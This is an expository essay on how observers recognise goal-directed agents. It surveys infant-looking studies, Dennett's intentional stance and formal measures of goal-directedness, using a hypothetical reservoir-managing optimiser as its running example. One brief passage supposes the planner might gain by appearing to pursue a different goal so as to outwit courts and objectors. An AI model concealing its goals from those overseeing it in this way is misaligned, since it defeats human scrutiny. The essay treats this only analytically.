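# How to recognise an agent that lacks a human-like mind or inner conflict

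## What it means to recognise an agent

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that is merely acted on. A person who closes a window is an agent, but the window and a gust of wind that slams it shut are not. Philosophers, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists all use the word, but beyond this rough contrast they disagree about what it takes to be an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that AI research has no standard definition either. OpenAI stresses that a system completes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own processes and tool use.

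People routinely recognise agents without a definition, using signs they know from humans and animals, such as wavering, mixed motives, visible feeling and a readiness to compromise. Recognition becomes difficult when a system shows none of these signs.

A hypothetical system runs the water supply of a river basin. It controls the pumps and sluices, has a budget, and can hire contractors and buy land. It chooses every action to maximise the amount of water in a certain reservoir in thirty years. In its first summer it sells water to buy an otherwise worthless quarry, because it will need the clay to line a dam in year twelve. When a court blocks the dam, the system sends surveyors to a second site the next morning. It never hesitates between options or regrets a past choice. It compromises with objectors only when doing so puts more water in the reservoir.

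This reservoir planner is a long-horizon optimiser, a system that selects its actions by their effects far in the future and judges those effects by one stable standard. The definition leaves open whether such a system is an agent and what goes on inside it. The example specifies only that the planner's behaviour is calm.

### Criteria and markers

A criterion is a condition that a system must meet to be an agent, according to some view. A marker is an observable sign that raises the probability that a system is an agent but isn't part of what agency is. For example, a footprint on a beach is a marker of a person, although leaving footprints isn't part of being a person, and the lack of footprints on a paved road doesn't show that no one has walked there.

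The weight of a missing marker depends on how often agents of the relevant kind would have left it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that nine in ten humans visibly hesitate before a hard choice, and that one in ten non-agents does something that looks like hesitation. A lack of hesitation is then nine times as likely from a non-agent as from a human (0.9 against 0.1), so an observer who sees none should divide the odds of agency by nine. But people learned to read hesitation in humans, and long-horizon optimisers may behave differently. Suppose that nine in ten of them would not hesitate even if they were agents. Both likelihoods are then 0.9, and the observer should not change the odds at all.

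All this assumes that hesitation is only a marker of agency. Someone who thinks an agent must have conflicting motives to master treats conflict as a criterion for agency, and on that view no calculation of likelihoods can show that the planner is an agent.

### The cues that make people see agents

*The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) sorts the cues for recognising an agent into three kinds. The first is human features, such as eyes, hands and a human way of moving. The second is self-propelled movement, where a thing starts or turns without a push. The third is behaviour that fits the situation, where a thing reaches the same end by different routes and takes an efficient one each time. Responsiveness, where two parties react to each other, is also a cue.

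Simple moving shapes can be enough to make people see agents. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Thirty-four undergraduate women watched it twice and wrote down what happened. Thirty-three of them described animate beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining woman used geometric terms almost throughout, but once called the large triangle "he".

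A second group of 36 women was told to treat the shapes as persons. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the "house" out of fear or for shelter. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied far more. One viewer in the first group described the disc as a girl who "hesitates and finally goes in". Hesitation is one of the signs the reservoir planner lacks, yet this viewer saw it when a piece of cardboard paused.

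Nobody saw the door as an actor, although it moved whenever a shape opened it. Heider and Simmel explain that the door never moved without a shape touching it, while the shapes also moved alone. If the reverse had been true, they argue, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle. They studied which arrangements on the screen produce which interpretation, and set aside whether the interpretation was correct. The film is not evidence about what agency is, and they did not present it as such.

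Adults' judgements may reflect years of watching cartoons, so psychologists tested infants, who look longer at what they do not expect. Researchers usually repeat one event until an infant's interest drops, then time how long the infant looks at each of two changed versions. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) used this method with moving circles. (The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires.) Infants first watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed the small circle either making the same jump or going straight across. Infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was the familiar movement, as if they had expected the circle to take the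 shorter path once the rectangle was gone. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the effect at nine and twelve months.

The control condition makes the design good. Other infants first saw the rectangle standing behind the small circle, so that the circle jumped over nothing. It still moved by itself, exactly as before, but these infants looked equally long at both test events. The first group's expectation therefore depended on seeing the circle jump for a reason, and not just on seeing it move by itself.

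Infants seem able to attribute goals to an object without seeing it move by itself. In *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999), Csibra, Gergely and colleagues hid the source of an object's motion by having it fly in from off the screen. It then just cleared an obstacle whose height varied. Infants of nine and twelve months again looked longer at the needless arc once the obstacle had gone. Biro and colleagues showed 42 twelve-month-olds a circle that another circle visibly knocked into flight, like a billiard ball. The infants still looked longer at the old arc than at the new straight path, though the result was modest and only just passed the usual threshold for significance (F(1,40) = 4.61, p < 0.05). Csibra adds that infants attribute goals more readily to things that move by themselves. Self-propulsion therefore acts as a useful but dispensable marker, while efficient adjustment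 to the situation is closer to what infants are tracking.

Scott and Baillargeon, in *Do Infants Really Expect Agents to Act Efficiently?*, reasonably object that the earlier experiments all showed infants odd or infrequent actions, so infants may look at a jump over nothing simply because it is odd. The control condition does not fully rule this out, since the control infants had grown used to pointless jumps by the time of the test. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, provide stronger evidence for the basic effect. They fixed their method and analysis in advance and tested 58 infants of about eleven months on six tasks with simple shapes seen from above. In the efficiency task, 47 infants looked longer when a shape that had been going around obstacles kept to its detour after the obstacles had moved (F(1,46) = 7.72, p = 0.008).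 However, infants showed no reliable sign of expecting a goal to belong to one shape and not to another, and across all six tasks together they did not look reliably longer at the unexpected outcome.

Sensitivity to efficiency may begin much earlier, at least with human actors. Liu et al. (2019) found that three-month-olds looked longer at an inefficient reach if the person's hand changed the object on contact. The effect disappeared when there was a short gap in space and time between the reach and the change.

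Csibra describes work in which 12-month-olds followed the "gaze" of a non-human object if it had responded to their actions. Beier and Carey (2013) argue that infants also detect agents by watching two other parties respond to each other, and that they do this through a separate, more context-sensitive mechanism.

The cues can conflict. Biro and colleagues give the example of one disc chasing another. The fleeing disc swerves and changes speed unpredictably, while the chaser follows at constant speed, like a heat-seeking device. If the cue is self-propelled, irregular movement, the fleeing disc is the animate one and the chaser could be a mere mechanism, but the chaser looks alive if the cue is adjustment to a goal.

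The reservoir planner resembles the chaser but is even harder to recognise as an agent. According to Csibra, an observer interprets an action by relating what a thing does to the obstacles it faces and the end it reaches. Twelve-month-olds who see two of these can infer the third. They infer a goal they never see achieved from the path of a chase, and a hidden obstacle from a jump. But a neighbour who watches the planner buy a quarry sees only the action, because the end is thirty years off and the obstacle is a dam wall that nobody has built. Efficient action is the planner's strongest cue, but a human observer may never see enough of it at once. This is a reason to take seriously Crook's argument that AI systems lack the cues people rely on.

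### Five things that people call conflict

"It never compromises" could be several different observations about the planner, because people use the word "conflict" for at least five things.

A trade-off means giving up some of one good for more of another at a settled rate. A tenant takes a smaller flat to be nearer work, but would take the bigger one if it cost fifty pounds less. The choice involves no inner conflict because she has settled how much each flat is worth to her. The planner makes trade-offs constantly, giving up pumping capacity for storage at whatever rate leaves the most water at the end. Liu et al. (2017) describe a "naïve utility calculus", in which an observer infers how highly an agent values a goal from how much the agent will give up to reach it.

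An agent can make inconsistent choices over time without inner conflict. Suppose a man is offered 100 pounds in 30 days or 110 in 31, and he prefers to wait for the 110. A month later, when the same two payments are due today and tomorrow, he takes the 100. A single rule that discounts money steeply for the first day of delay and gently after that would produce both choices, so they don't show that he was in conflict at either moment.

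Competition between internal processes happens within a single moment. People take longer to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green than when they see a row of green crosses, because reading the word and seeing the ink push towards different answers. These two processes compete without having aims or bargaining with each other.

Bargaining also requires parts that each have aims and some power to block the outcome. For example, a company's sales department wants to launch a product in March, but the safety department wants September and can withhold its signature. They settle on launching in March in only one country. Each department is a subagent, meaning that it is part of a larger system and can itself be described as pursuing an aim. People disagree about whether a single human mind contains anything like these departments.

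Finally, felt struggle is an experience. A man who has given up smoking passes a tobacconist and feels the pull of a cigarette and the strain of resisting it. If he walks by at his usual pace, nobody watching would know he was struggling.

"Inner conflict" here means opposition between motives or processes in one system that no settled rate of exchange resolves. This definition excludes trade-offs, so the reservoir planner need not have inner conflict just because it gives up one thing for another. Inconsistent choices are at most evidence of inner conflict.

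### Thin and human-like psychology

There is a similar ambiguity about whether the planner has a mind. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, begin with the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a state of the chicken. They suggest that infants start with the first kind of explanation, which requires no idea of a mind, so the infant experiments show that infants recognise goals but not that they attribute mental states.

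The two explanations differ when the planner's behaviour does not fit the facts. Suppose the planner's records list a dam as sound when it has cracked, and the planner keeps pumping water behind it. A stored state that represents the dam as sound explains the pumping, whereas the dam's real condition does not. If the planner has states like this, which function as beliefs, and others that function as goals and plans, it has a thin psychology. Describing it this way leaves open whether it has feelings or is conscious.

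Human-like psychology includes all of that, plus features such as emotion, temptation, self-reflection and felt effort. A human manager in the planner's post might be tempted by a contractor's bribe, struggle to refuse it, and later worry about whether filling the reservoir was worth flooding a valley. The planner could have a rich thin psychology without any of this. Most of the signs that people look for in an agent, especially regret, are features of human-like psychology.

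### Two ways to be wrong

An observer can see an agent where there is none, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did with cardboard shapes, or miss an agent that is there. The first error leads to misplaced trust, blame or sympathy. The second has a more practical effect, because someone who takes the planner for a fixed mechanism will expect it to stop when its usual route is blocked and will not be watching the second site. Cues drawn from humans encourage both errors, since a pausing disc has them and the planner mostly does not. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) describes a symposium whose participants questioned whether human agency should be the benchmark for other systems.

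Dropping that benchmark means saying what the criterion is instead, and there are seven main answers:

- Agents are systems that an observer predicts best by attributing goals to them.
- Agents are systems that adapt to the consequences of their actions, so that different consequences would have led to different behaviour.
- Agents must have beliefs, desires and intentions, and these must produce what they do.
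- Agents must govern their own conflicting motives, which is the requirement that fits the reservoir planner worst.
- Agents are coalitions of bargaining parts, and a single will is what a successful bargain looks like from outside.
- Agents are living systems that maintain themselves, and act because they would otherwise fall apart.
- Agency is several properties and not one, so a system can have some of them without the rest.

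## The view that agents are systems best predicted by their goals

Daniel Dennett's account of agency begins with three ways to predict what a thing will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended, as people do when they use an alarm clock without knowing what is inside it. An observer who takes the intentional stance works out what the thing ought to believe, given what it can detect, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

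Dennett calls anything that people can usefully predict in this way an intentional system. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes his view that whether something qualifies is "settled pragmatically, without reference to whether the object really has beliefs". He adds that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not any computer is conscious.

The predictions need not be exact. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimates that the intentional stance usually rules out only ninety per cent of the legal moves in a chess game. If a player has thirty legal moves, that leaves three, which is far better than guessing.

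The reservoir planner is an easy case for this view. A neighbour who knows what the planner is trying to achieve can predict that it will look for another site once a court blocks the dam, without knowing anything about its software. Her prediction rests only on what it would be rational for the planner to do, so she doesn't need to assume that it has feelings or inner conflict. Inner conflict would probably make the planner harder to predict, just as a person torn between two jobs is less predictable than one who has made up her mind. Dennett's view still counts people who waver as agents, because an observer can attribute both wants to them and accept more errors. But the planner's steadiness makes it a clearer example of an agent on this view, whereas we ordinarily take inner conflict as a sign of agency.

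### Why Dennett calls the patterns real

Dennett uses pictures made of 900 dots to explain when a pattern that is useful for prediction is real and not just a convenient fiction. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white, and then flips some of the dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but giving the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer if few dots were flipped. Dennett says a pattern exists in the data if some description is more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If so many dots are flipped that the rule no longer shortens the description, he sees no point in insisting that the pattern is still there.

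Dennett carries the idea over to goals with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. Nothing else governs the grid, yet in principle its cells could form a general-purpose computer that plays chess. The one Dennett describes would take about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell over a few hundred thousand ticks. She could also notice that it is playing chess and work out White's best move in her head.

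The second method is riskier, because the chess program may play badly and stray debris may break the machine. But it takes far less computation, whether or not anything in the grid struggles or has experiences. Dennett thinks people treat each other as having beliefs and desires for the same reason. People can predict that someone will duck when a brick comes at him, but they couldn't do so by tracing light from the brick to his eye and signals from there to his muscles.

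### Weighing "agent" against "device"

Dennett gives no procedure for deciding when the intentional stance is the better choice, but Bayes' rule provides one. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a mouse can move in four directions, and an observer starts with odds of 1 to 100 that it is an agent seeking cheese rather than a device that moves at random. An agent would make each move towards the cheese with probability 0.9, and a random device would do so with probability 0.25, so each such move is 3.6 times as likely from an agent. After five of these moves, the likelihood ratio is 3.6 to the fifth power, or about 605, which raises the odds to about 6 to 1.

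Suppose the sixth move is in a wrong direction, and an agent's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong directions. This move then has probability 0.033 under "agent" and 0.25 under "device". This one error lowers the odds in favour of "agent" to about 0.8 to 1, undoing much of the earlier evidence.

Real devices seldom move at random, so a fair test needs better rivals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supply them in four steps:

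1. They describe a device as a rule that goes directly from what the system has observed and done so far to the probability of each next action.
2. They describe an agent as a goal together with a rate of error. The agent takes a best action for its goal most of the time and some other action the rest of the time.
3. They average over all the device descriptions to get the probability of the observed behaviour under "device", and do the same with the agent descriptions. Because every description gets only a share of the weight, neither side can win just by having one description that happens to fit in hindsight.
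4. They give the two sides equal prior odds. The probability that the system is an agent is then the "agent" figure divided by the sum of both figures.

The experiment used a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. A device can react only to its last move and what is in front of it. With four possible moves and six kinds of cell, that makes 24 situations and about 10^14 possible deterministic devices. An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability each explanation gave to the path. Lower values are better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

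| Path | Cost as device | Cost as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight run to the magenta balloon favours "agent" by about 940 to 1. The roundabout run to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it favours "agent" by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident and the longer path contains more evidence. A system can therefore pursue its goal inefficiently and still count as an agent on this test.

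An observer may fail to recognise an agent that changes its goals unless the observer's description of agents allows for such changes. The figure of 30.3 for the switching path comes from a version of the agent description in which goals can change along the way. With one fixed goal the figure was 92.1, and the observer would have taken the system for a device. Missing an agent because it wavers is the opposite of the mistake that people are likely to make with the reservoir planner.

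The random path came out as 92 per cent likely to be a device, but both explanations fit it badly. The method must classify everything as either a device or an agent. The wall-follower's result also depends partly on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues concede that one might be tempted to say it "wants to avoid walls", but avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the method never tested that description.

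Outside the grid, they discuss a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer, all examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, so a physical explanation is better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. A bacterium that swims straight on while sugar is increasing, and turns more often when it is decreasing, seems to be a similar case. By this reasoning, ant colonies and companies look more like clear agents. "The firm wants to launch in March" is far shorter than an account of what each employee will do, and it predicts a good deal.

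### Measuring how strongly behaviour points at a goal

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that something is an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead calculate how goal-directed a system is, by measuring how much better an observer predicts its choices if she assumes it is pursuing a given goal.

The observer first draws up a causal model of the situation, marks some variables as the system's decisions, and chooses a utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes. In one example, the decision is which way a mouse runs, and the score is +1 if it gets the cheese and -1 if it doesn't.

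She then needs to know what a system with that goal would do. Assuming perfect choices would underrate agents that pursue their goals imperfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average score that a system could achieve and, for each one, find the most random policy that achieves it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. The most random policy adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. In a single decision under this policy, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its score, at a rate set by a number called the rationality parameter.

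Last, she picks whichever of these policies best predicts the real system and compares it with pure chance:

goal-directedness = average of [log(probability of the actual choice under the best-fitting policy) − log(probability of that choice by chance)]

Suppose the mouse runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and the average log probability it gives to the mouse's choices is -0.50. A policy that picks left or right at random gives an average of -0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that runs at random scores zero. A mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices are perfectly predicted by the hypothesis that it is trying to get as little cheese as possible. MacDermott and colleagues note that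 one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, she can search through a class of utility functions and report the highest score. The experimenters tested both versions in a grid of four rows and ten columns, with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes pushed the system towards it. Measured goal-directedness fell towards zero as they made the system's moves more random. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. The score for the official goal fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach the target. The score from the open search stayed higher, because the system always went to the nearest target squares, and the narrower goal of reaching just those squares fitted its behaviour better than the official one.

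This formula compares goal-based predictions only with chance. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one would score 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues' comparison puts the thermostat on the borderline, so the two methods are not interchangeable.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem relevant to the reservoir planner, whose goal lies thirty years away. If everything the planner does today affects the distant water level only through the state of the basin tomorrow, then the planner must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards the distant level. An observer therefore need not wait thirty years for evidence, but she would have to measure everything through which today's actions affect the distant level, including who owns the quarry. A high score would then show that the planner is steering tomorrow's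 state towards something, but not that its goal concerns water. She would also need a simulation to try out other policies in the same environment, because a real river basin cannot be rerun.

The choice of variables matters even more for language models. If the observer allows elaborate enough goals, any system that acts without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. For a coding model, it would be better to measure whether its choices predictably make the program work. Even then, a low score may mean that the observer has left out the variable its goal concerns. MacDermott and colleagues describe the measure as showing how much evidence of goal-directedness a set of variables provides, and they warn that a goal which predicts behaviour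 well in one environment may fail to do so in another. They suggest that the causal test of Kenton and colleagues (2023), which checks how behaviour changes under interventions, may help to separate true goals from accidental ones.

### Every system fits some goal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, expose a difficulty for all such tests. They imagine a theorist who knows exactly how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and who wants to list every combination of goal and beliefs for which that behaviour would be the best possible. She represents each combination as an imagined environment with a success signal. The environment is what the system "believes" its surroundings are like, which may differ from what they are really like. The system's goal is to succeed at least once.

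McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. If the system acts without randomness, there is also an imagined environment in which no other behaviour would do as well. To construct it, the theorist supposes that the system believes any departure from its actual behaviour will destroy all hope of success. A falling stone, for example, can be interpreted as believing that any other path would be fatal. They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", and in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) they question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose.

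The theorem rules out defining an agent as anything whose behaviour is optimal for some goal, but Dennett's own test survives. The stone's supposed belief contains a complete list of what the stone will do, so it is no shorter than the behaviour and saves the observer nothing. It is equivalent to sending all 900 dots. The ideal version of Orseau and colleagues' test also penalises length, halving a description's weight for every extra bit. MacDermott and colleagues block the trivial goal by scoring outcomes and not the system's own actions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet determine which interpretations are better, and suspect that the answer depends on the limits on a system's memory and computing power.

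An example adapted from their work also shows how hard it is to infer beliefs from behaviour. A stranded machine needs at least one distress call to get through, and cannot tell whether its first call did. If the call got through, which is 90 per cent likely, only channel A will work for a second one. If it didn't, only channel B will. The machine should use channel B, because its choice matters only if the first call failed. An observer who inferred its beliefs from this choice might conclude that it was certain the first call had failed, when it was ignoring the cases in which a second call would gain it nothing.

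### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He described a machine that can hold a written conversation without working anything out, because its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and replies with the next line. Block thought the machine had no intelligence, and that any intelligence in its replies was its programmers'.

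A giant lookup table also poses a problem for Dennett's view of agency. A second reservoir planner could consist of a table with a row for every possible history of gauge readings, prices and court rulings, and an action written beside each. It would behave exactly like the original, so both must get the same score on every behavioural test. Orseau and colleagues' test would probably classify the table as an agent, because a table this large is an extremely long description, while "it wants to fill the reservoir" is short. The devices in their grid world are also tables, but small ones.

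One reply is that no such table could exist. If the planner gets one of ten readings each day, a table covering a hundred days needs 10¹⁰⁰ rows, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that behaved like this for long would have to calculate. The closest example that Orseau and colleagues discuss is a network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but describing it as wanting to win is easy. Unlike Block's machine, however, the network has to respond sensibly to positions that nobody has listed.

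This reply keeps the intentional stance useful in practice, but it makes the right kind of internal process the criterion of agency and treats predictable behaviour only as good evidence of that process. Dennett need not accept that criterion. In *Real Patterns* he shows that two quite different processes can print almost the same striped picture, and argues that it can be reasonable to use the simplest description even when one knows which process was responsible. He could accept that the table is an intentional system and require nothing more. That is sensible for someone trying to stop the reservoir from flooding a valley, since the table will send surveyors to the second site just as promptly. But it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that an agent must act for a reason of its own.

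### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use variations on the mouse example to criticise the formal measures, particularly MacDermott and colleagues'.

In one case there is no cheese in the grid. No route is better than any other, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering, and both score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but less so of the intentional stance, which attributes beliefs as well as goals. A mouse that checks each corner once and then moves on is easy to predict if we assume it believes there may be cheese. McGregor and colleagues' imagined environments allow for this kind of mistaken belief, but a score based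 on the real grid does not.

Another case replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so its best behaviour is again the same as random behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing is goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may already resolve the stone case. However, a paralysed mouse would also score zero, because behaviour alone does not show whether a system lacks a goal or lacks the ability to pursue it.

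In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on whether the observer counts the mouse as affecting the outcome, but the formula gives zero either way, because when all options have the same value, the most random policy is pure chance. Zero seems right, since a mouse that wanted to fall into the hole couldn't show it unless the observer also recorded how quickly it got there.

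Their objection about the grain of goals, or how narrowly a goal is specified, is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to a goal produces another goal, and there is no end to the conditions one could add. In the grid with the cliff, for example, the search settled on a narrower goal than the one the experimenters had set. If someone swaps the cheese for bread and the mouse still runs to it, the mouse doesn't want only cheese. But each such experiment rules out some candidates and leaves others. The reservoir planner might be maximising water or the reading on the gauge that measures it. The two goals could predict the same purchases for thirty years, then different ones when the gauge broke.

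Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each able to watch the other. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be a poor tracker or may be bluffing, and an observer can't tell which without modelling what each mouse expects of the other. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same difficulty can arise with the planner, because courts and objectors try to predict it, and it may do best by appearing to pursue a different goal.

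### Whether dependence on the observer makes agency unreal

Rajcic and Søgaard therefore conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property. A score measures how well a system fits the observer's model, and a different model would give a different score. They still see some value in such measures, but want researchers to state the assumptions behind them. They also propose studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents.

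Whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on the observer's choices, but this doesn't show that its agency is only apparent. A train's speed also depends on what it is measured against, and the train still moves. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. Once the observer has fixed the goals, the rival descriptions and the variables, however, the system's behaviour determines the result, and anyone else who makes the same choices will get the same answer.

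Dennett also accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour. He imagines Jones and Brown, who bet on what a woman called Ella will do. Both have accounts of her beliefs and desires that are good enough to make money, but the accounts differ on important points, and only Brown predicts that she will kill herself. Even if she does, Dennett thinks Jones may reasonably count this as one of the errors he expected to make, as Brown does when he gets her dinner order wrong. There may be no deeper fact about which account describes her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival accounts of a mind to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison is too mild, because rival accounts, unlike the two scales, can lead to different predictions.

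Many readers will find this hard to accept in Ella's case, because it seems that she either intended to die or did not. But this doesn't make every account of her equally good. Jones and Brown both predict better than chance, and an observer who bet on a bad account of Ella would lose money. Dennett contrasts them with astrologers, who also see elaborate patterns in events but get rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

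By Dennett's definition of a pattern, the short description of the planner in terms of its goals exists whether or not anyone needs it. A being with unlimited computing power would predict every purchase from the physics and have no use for goals, but the pattern would still exist, just as the grid of ten trillion cells plays chess even for someone who can calculate every cell. This answers the objection that people merely talk as if the planner were an agent because they can't follow its mechanism. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from the same idea. It argues that if attributing agency to AI systems is useful, and perhaps indispensable for explaining them, this is at least good evidence that they are agents. This conclusion allows that agency may consist in something other than being best predicted by goals, which Dennett's position rules out.

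Dependence on the observer therefore weakens claims about what a system wants more than claims that it wants something. Two engineers may disagree for decades about whether the reservoir planner wants water or a gauge reading, and the question may have no answer until the gauge breaks, but both will still expect surveyors at the second site the morning after the ruling.

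## The view that agents are systems that adapt to the consequences of their actions

The two engineers could rig the gauge instead of waiting for it to break. They would set it to show a full reservoir from next year onwards, whatever the water level, and tell the planner that they had done so. The planner will then keep pumping if it wants water, but it will have no reason to if it wants a high reading.

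This experiment changes what the planner's actions lead to, and the engineers look for a change in its behaviour. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base a definition of agency on experiments like this one. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price because of the profit it expects is an agent on this definition, because it would probably charge more if it found out that customers now cared less about price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

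Predictive tests of agency consider only what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices could therefore wrongly classify a rock as an agent. They add that the comparison fails when a system makes a single choice between two options, because the record of that choice is so short that describing it in terms of a goal can't make it shorter. Even a system that simple can adapt to the consequences of its actions, so an experimenter can still test whether it does.

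### Changes the system can learn about

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it sometimes slides the other way. In the graph, one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

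Each variable also has a rule that fixes how it depends on the variables before it. Kenton and colleagues represent each rule with a further variable, called a mechanism variable. The mechanism behind the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is. The mechanism behind getting the cheese is how likely the cheese is to be on each side, and the mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's policy.

Causal models usually treat mechanisms as independent of each other. For example, the law that makes air colder at higher altitudes is the same in flat and mountainous countries. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between mechanisms and use them to detect agents. If the mouse changes its policy when the ice gets more slippery, an arrow runs from the ice to the policy, even though the ice acts on the mouse only after the mouse has chosen.

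An experimenter can change the mouse's world with or without its knowledge. Suppose the mouse plays the game many times and can revise its policy only between rounds. If she moves the cheese to the other side in every round, the mouse can learn about the change and adapt. If she waits until the mouse has settled on going right and then moves the cheese for only one round, it will go right and probably miss the cheese. Only the first experiment tests for agency, because even a perfect agent would fail the second. If the subjects are people, she can tell them about the change.

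### When the mouse should turn left

In Kenton and colleagues' example, the mouse ends up where it chose to go with probability p = 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, or slip to the left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is on that side:

chance of cheese after choosing right = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

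Choosing left gives the remaining 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. They also swap if she instead leaves q unchanged and makes the floor so slippery that p falls to 0.25.

A failure to adapt counts against agency only when adapting would have improved the outcome, so smaller changes may not show whether a system is an agent. When q is 0.6, for example, going right is still better than going left, by 0.55 to 0.45, and a mouse that kept going right would be no less of an agent.

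### From experiments to agents

The full procedure finds agents without assuming in advance which variables are decisions or goals:

1. The experimenter lists the variables and adds a mechanism for each. For the mouse this makes six.
2. She takes each ordered pair of variables, fixes all the others, varies the first and draws an arrow if the second responds. She repeats this under different settings of the others, because some influences appear only in certain conditions. If p were 0.5, for instance, the mouse's choice would make no difference to where it landed, and it would have no reason to respond to the position of the cheese.
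3. For each arrow between two mechanisms, she checks whether the first variable matters for its own sake. She makes everything downstream ignore that variable, lets the system learn this, and sees whether the response remains. If the mouse gets the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, it stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Nothing lies downstream of getting the cheese, so that arrow remains.
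4. She then cuts off the effects of the responding variable. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, it should stop adapting to the cheese. A response that continued anyway would not be for the sake of its consequences, and she discards it.
5. She marks a variable as a decision if its mechanism receives one of the surviving arrows, and as a goal if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and goals that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

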